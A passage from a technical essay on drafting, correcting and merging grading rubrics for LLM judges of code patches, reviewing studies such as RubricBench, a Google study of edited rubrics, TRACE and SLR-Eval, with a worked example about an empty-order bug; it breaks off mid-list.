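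For example, the model might draft three rubrics for the shop's bug. Rubric A requires only that an empty order give 0, so the second model might produce the patch that catches every error. If that patch gets 100% of the points from A, 50% from B and 30% from C, A's reward is the average, 0.6. Rubric B also requires that a missing price cause an error. If the patch produced from B gets 100%, 100% and 70% on the same three rubrics, B's reward is 0.9, and training moves the model towards rubrics like B.

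Chen and colleagues tested the result on 700 questions about health, finance, law and research. They ranked answers from eight models with the generated rubric and again with the expert one, then compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The version with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.17 before any training, 0.32 after the training on examples and 0.45 at the end of training. GPT-5.2, a much larger general model, reached 0.43 with rubrics about half as long.

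Telling good answers apart was harder. The correlation was only 0.21 among the three answers that scored highest on the experts' rubric. Chen and colleagues did not test the model on code, although its training included code.

The reward also can't penalize an omission that no rubric covers. If none of the eight rubrics mentions `mean_or_zero`, a patch that ignores the helper loses no points, so training doesn't teach the model to use it. Some criteria in the paper's sample rubric also combine too many conditions. One about radiocarbon dating covers how the isotope forms and decays, how laboratories measure it and how they convert the result to calendar years.

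### How drafts compare with human criteria

The most direct comparison is *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. Coding makes up 23.9% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that are easy to misjudge. In many, the worse answer is much longer, better formatted or more confident.

Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Most of the resulting rubrics have four to six criteria. LLM judges then picked the better of two answers, a task where guessing is right about half the time. They used no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the human one.

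| Judge | Criteria | All pairs | Coding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | None | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Its own | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Human | 84.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Its own | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Human | 85.3% | 88.2% |

Accuracy is about 27 percentage points lower with model-written criteria than with human ones overall, and 29 to 34 points lower on coding. Gemini-3-Flash judged 56.4% of all pairs correctly with no rubric, so its own criteria hardly helped. Using more compute to draft up to 32 rubrics per task barely changed its accuracy, while two randomly chosen human criteria raised it to 75.4%.

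The judges' ability to apply criteria can't explain this. On a sample of 100 pairs, human raters were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with Gemini's.

A rubric drafted by a model can reverse which answer scores higher. In one of the coding tasks, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wants it to "handle all the cases". The human rubric requires the answer to say that this is unrealistic and to define which queries it supports. The model's rubric requires the code to handle every case, using a particular library and design pattern that the user never mentioned. Under the model's rubric, an answer that falsely claims to cover everything therefore scores higher than one that is honest about its limits.

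The gap is this large partly because Zhang and colleagues looked for answers that mislead judges, including cases where judge models had made several reasoning errors. It is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. The models are also old by now, and they were given only the instruction, without a repository or reference solution. Even so, the gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, so a somewhat better model does not seem to be enough to close it.

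*Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study used two models to draft rubrics in four ways, for judging whether an AI agent has reproduced the experiments in a research paper. Giving the models extra material for drafting made scores from their rubrics agree much more closely with scores from the reference rubrics, and the best setup came close to the human baseline.

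The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A research paper describes its methods and results at length, so a model can find many of the criteria in the text. The short instructions in *RubricBench* leave important requirements unstated, and the model has to work out that an honest answer should refuse part of the request. The measures also differ. Hong and colleagues test whether two rubrics give similar scores, and a draft can do well on that measure even if it lacks one decisive criterion. In *RubricBench*, missing that criterion often means choosing the wrong answer.

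For a bug in a large repository, the code and the reference solution contain much of the information needed to write the criteria, but the reasons a maintainer would reject a patch are often not written down.

### Why similar wording is a poor test

Measuring how closely a draft resembles a human rubric can be a misleading test of the draft, and the results of Dhole and Agichtein show why. The test is easy to run because it needs only the two lists of criteria, without any answers or verdicts.

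The drafted rubrics were compared with the physicians' rubrics for similarity in several ways. ROUGE-L counts words that two texts share in the same order, and an LLM judge rated similarity of meaning. Both measures compare each criterion with its closest match in the other rubric. One physician-written answer to each of 300 medical questions was then scored with both rubrics, and the two sets of scores were correlated.

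| How the model drafted the rubric | Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | Similar meaning | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.192 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Random examples | 0.237 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Trained to imitate human rubrics | 0.253 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| Trained by trial and error, mainly for similarity | 0.248 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| Retrieved examples, without reasoning first | 0.269 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

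More than half of the reward weight for the model trained by trial and error was for similarity to the human criteria. It beat a model given random examples on every measure of similarity, but its scores agreed with the physicians' scores less than those of a model given no examples did. The method with the closest wording also had the best correlation, so similarity is somewhat informative, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between drafts.

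A small change in wording can reverse a criterion. "A missing price causes an error" and "A missing price causes no error" share almost every word, yet a patch that meets one fails the other. Similarity scores also don't account for the points attached to each criterion, and they count all omissions equally. A draft that lacks only the criterion about hidden errors would look very similar to the human rubric but would still let the shop's bad patch pass. Conversely, two people can write rubrics that look quite different but give the same verdicts.

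The correlation in the table is based on only one answer per question, so it shows whether two rubrics give high scores on the same questions. It doesn't show whether they rank several answers to one question alike, which is what a coding benchmark needs. A better test is to score several patches for the same bug with both rubrics and compare the rankings, much as Tkachenko and colleagues do with answers in other fields.

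### Faults in drafts and how to find them

Most faults in the draft criteria show up when a judge applies them to a few patches, including the reference solution and at least one known bad patch. The examples here are invented for the shop's bug.

| Fault | Example | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "The code handles errors well" | Nearly every patch meets it, even bad ones |
| Excessive | "An empty order gives 0" and "An empty order does not crash the function" | The two criteria almost always get the same verdict |
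| Copied from the reference | "The function stores the prices in a variable first" | Good patches fail if they differ from the reference |
| Factually wrong | "The patch catches the error that `mean_or_zero` raises for an empty list" | The reference solution fails it |
| Incomplete | No criterion about missing prices | A bad patch meets every criterion |

A criterion can have a high pass rate without being too generic. For example, every patch from a good model may return 0 for an empty order, but a rubric used to decide whether a patch is acceptable still needs that requirement. Removing it makes sense if the aim is only to rank models.

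Automatic drafting very often produces too many criteria. In *RubricBench*, three of the five drafting methods produced an average of 13 to 15 criteria per task, about three times as many as people wrote, and around 70% of those criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Hong and colleagues also found that drafts were too fine-grained. Chen and colleagues treat criteria as duplicates if they get the same verdicts on all the sampled answers, which is easy to check. But with only a few patches, two unrelated criteria can get the same verdicts by chance, so a person should review them before deleting one.

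Criteria copied from the reference are harder to detect, because the reference passes them. Yang, Pan and colleagues warn in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) that a plausible draft may penalise a valid alternative strategy. The demand for a particular library in the SQL example shows that this can happen even without a reference. The remedy is to include correct patches that solve the problem in different ways.

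Factual errors may be less frequent, but Shi and colleagues report that engineers at Google had to correct errors or invented details in nine drafts. A criterion that every patch fails is either hard to meet or wrong, and the reference solution usually shows which.

A draft may also work well with one judge but badly with another. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found that models write sensible criteria and can apply their own. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites the same research as showing that the rubrics are much less consistent across models. It is therefore safest to test a draft with the model that will do the judging.

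Missing criteria are the most serious fault, because nothing in the draft points to them. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of a rubric that lacks an essential criterion and so leaves a factual error unchecked. The bad answers that Tkachenko and colleagues generate can help find such gaps. For the shop, a model could write the worst patch that still meets every criterion in the draft, and it might well produce the patch that catches every error. A reviewer that knows Python would notice the problem, and the team could add a criterion. This method is less likely to reveal the unused helper, because the reviewer would have to know that `mean_or_zero` exists and that the rest of the project uses it.

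## Having people write and correct criteria

A model can't draft a criterion about a convention it has never seen, so people have to supply some of the criteria. They can edit a model's draft, or write their own criteria before seeing the draft. They can also judge real answers and explain their decisions, and someone can then extract criteria from the explanations. The three methods differ in cost and in what they tend to miss.

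### Three ways to use people's time

Editing a model's draft is usually the quickest way for people to produce criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review automatically written rubrics, and expect this to take far less time than writing them from scratch. Six experts still spent about 150 hours correcting model drafts for *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit PowerPoint files, working in two rounds and swapping rubrics for the second. Those drafts included small scoring programs, so correcting plain-text criteria should take less time. The main risk is that editors focus on the criteria in the draft and overlook missing ones.

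The best figures on the cost of having people write rubrics come from medicine. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a rubric from OpenAI's o3 model cost about two cents. An engineer who first has to understand an unfamiliar bug may well need longer than a clinician reading one case.

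People who write criteria from the task description alone also miss problems that appear only when someone attempts the task. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared such rubrics with others drawn from people's work with an agent. The rubrics drawn from that work caught 17.9% more failures in data visualisation but about the same number in writing. Rubrics written by a model alone did worst. The agents' unaided attempts scored 98.3% on them in writing and 88.7% in data visualisation, which left little room to tell good work from bad.

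Teams should be careful about letting a model polish criteria that people wrote. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, found that agreement between the LLM judge and people fell by 15–20% when a model expanded the experts' wording. Adding concrete examples to the criteria improved agreement by 2–4%.

Extracting criteria from explanations can take little work if the explanations already exist, as they do in code reviews. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) infers criteria from experts' margin comments on documents. Each criterion records when it applies, what concern to raise, how it differs from neighbouring criteria, and some example comments. The method starts with a guess and revises it repeatedly. Mittal and colleagues use engineers' explanations of their choices. *SLR-Eval* (2026) starts from maintainers' discussions of proposed features, so its researchers mainly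 check and reword criteria.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi and colleagues) also began with people's reasons for preferring one result to another. Experts turned these reasons into a rubric with three groups of qualities, weighted 50%, 35% and 15%. People then scored real results, settled their disagreements and improved the definitions before the LLM judge received the rubric.

People's explanations of their choices cover only the issues raised by the answers they compared. If both patches in a pair let a missing price cause an error, the developer who chooses between them has no reason to mention it. The resulting rubric will then not require the error, and a later patch that hides it can pass.

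### What engineers at Google changed

Shi and colleagues at Google (not the team behind *Trace2Eval*) did the most detailed study of edited drafts for code. It covers bugs found by sanitizers, tools that check a running program for faults such as reading memory before anything has been stored there.

In the preliminary study of 52 patches for five bugs, the three researchers agreed more once they shared a rubric. When they used their own, their Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was only 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of a bug, about unnecessary changes and about requirements beyond correct behaviour, and they sometimes misread the code.

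Each of them judged the patches twice, once with their own rubrics and once with a colleague's, and the two sets of verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. Agreement was higher between two people using the same rubric, at 0.53 to 0.84. The sample is small, but it suggests that the wording of a rubric can matter more than who applies it.

The three researchers discussed their disagreements and designed a template covering the cause of the bug, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. They used it to write new rubrics, then gave these to three people who had not taken part before. The three judged the same 52 patches with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.66. However, the rubrics had an advantage because the researchers had already argued over those patches and knew which points needed explaining.

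For the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for 50 bugs from the bug report, the known fix and the template. Six of the researchers corrected the drafts. One person edited each draft and wrote down the reasons, and a second person checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts. Shi and colleagues measured the size of an edit as follows:

edit size = characters inserted, deleted or replaced / characters in the draft

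The median was 0.14, or 14% of the draft's length, and the largest was 0.70. This measures the amount of editing but not its importance, since deleting the word "not" changes three letters and reverses a requirement. The editors deleted text from 39 drafts, reworded 14 and added to 3. They gave five kinds of reason, and some drafts needed edits of more than one kind:

| Reason for the edit | Drafts | What the editors did |
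|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary requirements | 31 | Removed demands such as "changes must be minimal", or for extra tests and comments |
| Too close to the known fix | 10 | Allowed other correct fixes |
| Errors and inventions | 9 | Corrected, for example, a wrong explanation of the bug |
| Unclear scope | 6 | Specified, for example, which files a fix may change |
| Inconsistent style | 5 | Standardised terms and layout |

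Some faults probably remained in the rubrics. The paper's sample rubric, for a C++ class with a new variable that never receives a starting value, requires the fix to set the value where the class declares the variable. Setting it in every constructor, the code that runs when a program creates an object, would normally fix the bug too, so the requirement may be too narrow. Another rubric required extra dependencies for a file that a patch didn't use. The LLM judge rejected patches for supposed compilation errors, although they had compiled and passed the tests.

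### Did the corrections make the judge better?

To get human verdicts to compare with the LLM judge's, three of the researchers judged the same 115 patches for 48 of the bugs, using the corrected rubrics and without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. They agreed unanimously on 81 patches, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60. They disagreed on the other 34, most often because someone had overlooked a requirement (15 patches). The other causes were disagreement over unnecessary changes (9), ambiguous rubrics (8) and disagreement over whether the code was correct (2). After discussion, they classified 44 patches as valid and 71 as invalid.

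Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the patches with four kinds of guidance. The last two columns of the table follow from the precision and recall that Shi and colleagues report. Recall is the share of valid patches that the judge accepts, and precision is the share of accepted patches that are valid.

| What the judge received | Kappa, all 115 patches | Kappa, 81 unanimous patches | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) |
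|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 | 3 | 22 |
| Uncorrected draft | 0.38 | 0.52 | 15 | 19 |
| Uncorrected draft, no template | 0.29 | 0.33 | 8 | about 35 |
| Known fix, no rubric | 0.39 | 0.44 | 7 | 29 |

The uncorrected draft was no better overall than showing the judge the known fix. The draft made the judge stricter, so it accepted fewer bad patches but rejected more good ones.

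Correcting the drafts raised recall from 0.66 to 0.93, with the judge wrongly rejecting 3 good patches instead of 15. Precision also rose, from 0.60 to 0.65, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the removal of errors that had led the judge to accept invalid patches. But the judge accepted slightly more invalid patches than before, 22 instead of 19, so precision rose only because it accepted many more valid ones. The edits made the rubrics fairer to unusual fixes but no better at catching bad ones, which is consistent with most of the edits being deletions.

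The labels also favour the corrected rubrics, because the human raters used those rubrics too. Suppose a draft requires a fix to go in a particular file, and an editor deletes the requirement. The raters, reading the corrected rubric, accept a fix in another file. A judge using the draft would reject that fix, so its verdict would match the raters' labels less well than that of a judge using the corrected rubric, even if the editor had been wrong to delete the requirement.

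The raters were not independent of the editors either. Six of the paper's seven authors edited rubrics, so at least two of the three raters on every patch were also editors. They had also agreed on what a good rubric looks like.

An experiment outside programming shows how much a model's score can depend on how the labels were made. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4 had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided. The same answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The effect should be weaker for the Google raters because they never saw the judge's verdicts, but they did work from rubrics that the same model had largely written.

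A fairer test would have several engineers judge each patch, because single verdicts are so inconsistent. These engineers should maintain the code and not have seen any of the rubrics. The test could then measure how often each of the four kinds of guidance agrees with the majority verdict. The corrected rubrics would probably still beat the drafts, because ten drafts followed the known fix too closely and could reject an equally good one, which anyone would consider a mistake. But the advantage could be much smaller than the rise from 0.38 to 0.57.

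### Were the drafts complete, or did the editors miss the gaps?

Shi and colleagues take the small number of additions, compared with deletions, as a sign that the model tends to write too much rather than too little. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could also explain this. An editor may carefully check ten plausible requirements without thinking of one that is missing.

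Fairly complete drafts are likely in this case because the model had the known fix and a template, and sanitizer reports describe the fault in a standard form. Models given less information leave out much more. In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues gave the model only the user's instruction and found that five drafting methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria.

The best evidence on anchoring among developers comes from code review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs. Twenty-nine developers then wrote 72 reviews. They wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit freely. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this review but presented it as automatically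 generated.

The developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had reported. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers' final versions contained a median of 50%, the same as reviews written from scratch. The developers therefore found hardly any planted faults that weren't in the draft. They also commented mostly on lines flagged in the draft. Editing a draft didn't save time, and developers who did so commented on 371 different lines across all their reviews, compared with 484 for those who started from scratch.

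Developers who started from the complete list usually reported every planted fault. So anchoring does little harm when the draft is complete, but it makes omissions harder to notice. The programs had at most 528 lines and GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact figures won't apply to current tools. A better model would miss fewer faults, but people might also trust it more.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to writing a rubric. Four policy experts listed the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and mostly grouped or deleted topics rather than adding any. They ended with 12 topics, compared with 27 for the two who worked without the list.

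A longer list isn't necessarily better. When all four experts combined their work, they settled on 20 topics, five of which were entirely absent from GPT-4's list. Most of the five were rare, but one, advocacy by civil society groups, applied to 16% of the paragraphs in the first set of interviews. With two experts in each group, personal habits could explain much of the difference. Still, Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern of many deletions and few additions at Google.

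The small number of additions is therefore weak evidence that the Google drafts were complete. The second review doesn't confirm that they were, because the reviewer started from the same draft. The human labels don't confirm it either, since raters who follow a rubric may not look for faults it doesn't mention. Engineers could easily test completeness directly by listing the requirements for ten bugs before opening the drafts, then counting how many of those requirements the drafts lack.

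Tufano and colleagues suggest a similar order for code review, in which reviewers see the automatic review only after submitting their own comments. For a rubric, a short list in the engineer's own words is enough. The shop's engineer might write "use `mean_or_zero`" and "don't hide a missing price", then open the draft and see that it includes neither.

### Criteria change as people grade

Even an engineer who writes criteria first will miss some, because people need criteria to grade answers but discover some of them only by grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people revise their criteria while they grade, and called this criteria drift.

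The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, lets the user edit them, and collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on sample answers. Nine professionals who had built products on language models tried it. The standard task was to check a model that picked out up to three well-known names from a tweet and described each one. The model had instructions not to extract hashtags.

The participants' criteria changed in two ways. They wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and they sometimes gave an old criterion a new meaning. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to accept those in which most names were. Others realized they had never decided what the rule about hashtags meant. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another accepted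 the name without the hashtag symbol.

Two participants graded some answers before choosing criteria, and both found this useful. One of those who chose criteria before grading said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

The study was small. Participants had at most 40 minutes and worked mostly on a task they hadn't chosen, so some of the drift may have come from people getting to know the task. An engineer who knows a repository well might change fewer criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would eliminate the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced.

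In a later study, *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners correct a model's scores for things like essays and job applications. The practitioners also found their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete.

The Google study contains what looks like an example in code. The editors had deleted "changes must be minimal" as an unnecessary requirement. When the raters later judged real patches, they disagreed over unnecessary changes in nine of them, and the same issue caused nine of the LLM judge's 25 errors. Shi and colleagues propose a universal rule that a patch with unnecessary changes is invalid. The model's wording of the requirement may have been too vague, but the patches showed that the rubrics needed a criterion for unnecessary changes.

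When people revise criteria after seeing answers, they may improve them or only lower the standard. If every patch from a model repeats code that is already in the repository, a tired reviewer may start to accept the repetition as normal. Zhang and colleagues guard against this kind of influence by forbidding people to see any answers while they write criteria. This precaution is reasonable, because someone who already prefers one answer can easily write criteria that favour it. They still try out some finished rubrics on answers that the writers haven't seen. People can combine writing criteria without seeing answers and revising them later if they write first, look at answers afterwards and record why they change anything.

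### Grading patches before freezing the rubric

The evidence on anchoring and drift suggests this order of work for a bug:

1. An engineer reads the bug report and the surrounding code, and lists the main requirements without seeing a draft.
2. The engineer opens the model's draft, compares it with the list, and corrects it. A second engineer checks the changes and the reasons for them.
3. Both engineers separately grade a varied sample of patches. They first decide whether they would accept each patch, and only then apply the rubric.
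4. Wherever their own decision and the rubric disagree, they discuss whether to change the criterion or the decision, and write down why.
5. After any change, they grade the earlier patches again.
6. They freeze the rubric when a fresh batch of patches leads to no more changes.

The overall decision comes first in step 3 because scoring a patch against the rubric can't show what the rubric leaves out. If an engineer would reject a patch that meets every criterion, either a criterion is missing or the engineer is applying a standard that the team doesn't share. The written reason helps tell these cases apart.

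Suppose the shop's rubric forbids the patch from changing any other function. One of the sample patches also repairs `average_rating`, which divides by zero in the same way. Both engineers like the patch, so they now allow changes to functions with the same fault. This revision is sensible because they can defend it without appealing to how often models make such changes. The fact that most patches hide the missing price would not be a good reason to allow it.

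The sample needs the same mix of good and bad patches as the earlier check of the draft. If no suitable patches exist, people can make them. For *PPT-Eval*, experts simulated different levels of completion to see whether their rubrics gave the right amount of credit. Shi and colleagues at Google also propose trying rubrics on a varied set of patches before using them.

Another model can't replace the engineers in step 4. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure in which a model finds the parts of a rubric on which several LLM judges disagree and rewrites them more clearly, without human labels. The clearer wording made the judges agree more with one another, but no more with people.

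No study has established how many patches are enough. Twenty, the number EvalGen's user suggested, seems reasonable for a shared rubric that will cover hundreds of tasks. For a single bug, five to ten varied patches may be all a team can manage. The patches from this stage should not appear in the later test of the LLM judge, because the engineers have adjusted the rubric to fit them.

People's standards can also shift after the rubric is frozen. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves and included control ideas to measure how much each person's standards had changed between waves. A benchmark team can measure this drift by having its engineers regrade a few old patches every few months. If their verdicts have changed, earlier and later scores may not be comparable.

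This grading takes time, and Shi and colleagues did not measure even how long the editing took. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) cites an estimate of 16 minutes for a person to review one patch. At that rate, two engineers who each grade six sample patches spend more than three hours on one bug, besides the time they need to write and correct the rubric. One engineer could review ten patches by hand in less time. The procedure makes sense for a benchmark that will test many models on the same bug, where people may eventually use the rubric to judge hundreds of patches.

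## Merging model-drafted and human criteria into one rubric

After the steps so far, a team has two lists of criteria for the same code, one from a model and one from engineers. Joining the lists would produce a rubric that repeats some requirements, contradicts itself on others and mixes precise wording with vague wording. A merged rubric should contain each requirement once. A model can do much of the merging, but someone has to decide which requirements are the same, and a wrong decision can change which patch scores higher.

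### The steps of a merge

No study seems to have compared complete merging procedures, but the following order avoids most of the known problems:

1. Give every draft criterion a label that shows where it came from, and put all of them in the same form, such as a statement that a patch either meets or doesn't meet.
2. Split any criterion that contains more than one condition.
3. Group the criteria that concern the same requirement.
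4. If two criteria contradict each other, look for the answer in a source, such as the bug report, the existing code or the project's written rules.
5. Drop criteria that no source supports and criteria that raters can't judge.
6. Write one criterion for each requirement that remains, and record which drafts it replaces and why.
7. Have people who know the code compare the result with both original lists and try it on a few patches.

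Splitting compound criteria comes before grouping because a compound criterion belongs to two groups at once and can cause unrelated groups to be merged. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines medical benchmarks, lists such "non-atomic" criteria among the common faults of rubrics.

In step 4, three criteria from one model shouldn't count as a majority against an engineer who disagrees, because they are not three independent opinions. If no source settles the matter, the maintainers have to decide, and until they do the rubric should accept both solutions.

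Step 5 needs care with code. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics often contain "phantom criteria", requirements that were never stated in the task, so an agent that does everything in the task still loses points. For a bug in a repository, though, the task description is too narrow a source of criteria. The shop's bug report doesn't mention `mean_or_zero`, but the neighbouring code makes it a fair requirement.

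### An example with eleven criteria

Suppose a model drafts six criteria (M1 to M6) for the shop's bug from the bug report, the repository and the patch the developers merged. Two engineers write five criteria (H1 to H5) before they see the draft.

| Draft | Criterion | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | An empty order gives 0 | Merge into criterion 1 |
| M2 | An empty order does not crash the function | Merge into criterion 1 |
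| M3 | The function handles errors properly and uses the repository's helper for averages | Split between criteria 3 and 4 |
| M4 | The patch changes only `average_price` | Conflict with H4; rewrite as criterion 5 |
| M5 | The patch adds a test for an empty order | Drop: no source asks for it |
| M6 | The code is clean and easy to maintain | Drop: too vague to judge |
| H1 | A missing price still causes an error | Merge into criterion 3 |
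| H2 | The patch uses `mean_or_zero` | Merge into criterion 4 |
| H3 | An empty order gives 0 and other orders give the right average | Split between criteria 1 and 2 |
| H4 | The patch may also repair `average_rating`, which has the same fault | Conflict with M4; rewrite as criterion 5 |
| H5 | An empty order gives `None`, because 0 looks like a real price | Drop: conflict with the project's test |

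Splitting M3 and H3 turns the 11 drafts into 13 requirements, four of which concern the result for an empty order. M1 and half of H3 are identical, and M2 adds nothing to them, because a function that returns 0 has not crashed. H5 contradicts them by requiring `None`, and it is dropped because the project already has a test that expects 0. The engineer who wrote H5 may be right that `None` would be a better design, but that would be a change to the project, not a requirement for this repair.

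M4 and H4 also conflict. The project's contribution guide, which in this invented case asks developers to fix a fault everywhere it occurs, supports H4. But M4 also contains a sensible idea, that a patch shouldn't rewrite unrelated functions, so the final wording keeps both requirements.

| Final criterion | Drafts | Who raised the point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An empty order gives 0 | M1, M2, H3 | Model and people |
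| 2. An order with priced items gives their average price | H3 | People |
| 3. If an item has no price, the resulting error reaches the caller | H1, M3 | People |
| 4. The patch obtains its average from `mean_or_zero`, directly or through another function | M3, H2 | Model and people |
| 5. The patch changes other functions only to fix the same division by zero | M4, H4 | Model and people |

Criterion 3 shows why recording provenance takes some thought. A simple record would credit the model as well as the engineer, because M3 also requires that the code "handles errors properly". But only the engineer's criterion specifies what a rater should do about a missing price.

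The engineers check the result by applying it to two patches. The patch that the developers merged meets all five criteria. The one that catches every error fails criteria 3 and 4.

### How TRACE builds its rubrics

In their TRACE framework (unrelated to *Trace2Eval*), Mittal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University merge criteria for whole datasets instead of single bugs. Each criterion in their shared rubrics is a scale for comparing two answers. For example, the scale for error handling in completions runs from "comprehensive error handling, fallback mechanisms" down to "minimal or no error handling".

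They build one rubric each for completion, chat and instructed edits:

1. GPT-4o reads 30 pairs of answers, five at a time, and lists the ways in which the answers differ. It does this three times, for 90 pairs in total. The prompt is an adapted version of the one in *VibeCheck*.
2. A model combines these differences into one list.
3. Three annotators pick the better answer in each of 30 pairs and briefly explain every choice, without seeing which answer the original developer preferred.
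4. A model reads the explanations, but not the code, and turns them into criteria.
5. A model merges the two lists into the final rubric.

Each of the three rubrics has ten criteria. The completion rubric includes "Conciseness and Simplicity", "Syntax and Structural Consistency" and "Error and Context Management". The edit rubric includes some criteria suited to its tasks, such as "Visual Presentation", which covers problems like text that is hard to read against its background.

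The merging prompt instructs the model to produce a minimal set of criteria that don't overlap, each described in fewer than 20 words, without merging distinct properties. These aims are hard to reconcile, and the criteria's names suggest that the model often dealt with this by joining two ideas in one criterion. Of the 30 names, 27 contain the word "and". Some join near-synonyms, as in "Brevity and Conciseness", while others join different properties. In the chat rubric, for example, "Error-Free and Clarity of Presentation" covers both whether the code contains errors and how well the answer is formatted.

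Mittal and colleagues later sort the 30 criteria into 16 broader themes, placing four criteria under two themes each. For example, "Error-Free and Clarity of Presentation" falls under both error handling and formatting. This is another sign that some criteria combine more than one quality.

### What this merge can distort

TRACE also passes the human criteria through a model twice. Suppose an annotator writes "the second one forgets a bracket, so I'd have to fix it before running anything". The first model has instructions to look for "deeper behavioral tendencies rather than surface traits", so it might turn this comment into a criterion about attention to detail. The second model then merges that criterion with others and shortens it. The final criterion still derives from the annotator's comment, but it may no longer mention the missing bracket that decided the choice.

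The annotators are also not the developers who made the original choices. For edits, the majority choice (counting the original developer's vote) matched that developer's choice in only two thirds of the 30 pairs. The explanations therefore sometimes give reasons for preferring the answer the developer rejected.

The wording of the GPT-4o prompt probably also helped produce some of the criteria, though this is an inference. The prompt doesn't mention code, but it lists "moral framing" and "creativity style" among the nuances to look for, and the final rubric for completions contains "Explanatory and Ethical Awareness" and "Creativity and Innovation". The completions in a pair differ by a median of five lines, so developers choosing between them seem unlikely to think much about ethics. But the paper illustrates the ethical criterion with code that hides personal data before logging it, and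 some real pairs may differ in that way. Running the first step again without the two phrases would show how much they contributed.

The same prompt tells the model to avoid obvious qualities such as clarity and conciseness, yet all three rubrics have criteria about both. Either the model did not follow the instruction or these criteria came from the annotators' explanations. In the second case, the human list supplied some of the most ordinary and useful criteria in the rubrics. But the prompt for reading the explanations gives conciseness as an example theme, so it may also have influenced the result.

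A compound criterion also makes later results harder to interpret. Mittal and colleagues find that one LLM judge, o3-mini, gives less weight to "Explanatory and Ethical Awareness" than developers do. This finding doesn't show whether the judge underweights explanations, ethics or both.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a check that could catch irrelevant criteria. A model plays five experts who propose the objectives of a task, then rate how well each criterion serves each objective on a scale from 0 to 3. The experts also rate some planted criteria, including generic statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring field. A criterion that belongs in the rubric should score clearly higher than the planted ones. For code completion, a team could plant a criterion from a rubric for essays, such as "considers several points of view",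 and check whether the ethical criterion scores any higher. Having real developers give the ratings would be safer, because a model that included an ethical criterion when drafting may well rate it as relevant.

These problems matter less for TRACE than they would for a benchmark that grades patches pass or fail. Mittal and colleagues describe their criteria as aids for diagnosing differences between judgments, not as definitive standards of good code. A criterion about ethics that rarely separates two completions does little harm in such an analysis, but in a task-specific rubric it could lower a good patch's score.

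### Merging against a written record

*SLR-Eval* tests whether agents can find and repair faults in a software design before anyone writes the code. Its 58 tasks come from design proposals for seven open-source projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and Python. Maintainers had discussed each proposal in public, with an average of 94 comments from 15 reviewers. One Kubernetes proposal, for example, let each application decide how long to hold scarce processors while it waited for more, and reviewers objected that administrators should decide this. An agent sees only the original proposal, the project's existing code and older discussions. It gets credit for raising the reviewers' objections and proposing the solutions they agreed on.

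The criteria therefore start as human judgments, but models write them down:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each read the proposal and the discussion and draft yes/no criteria independently. Three models are less likely than one to miss a point in a long discussion.
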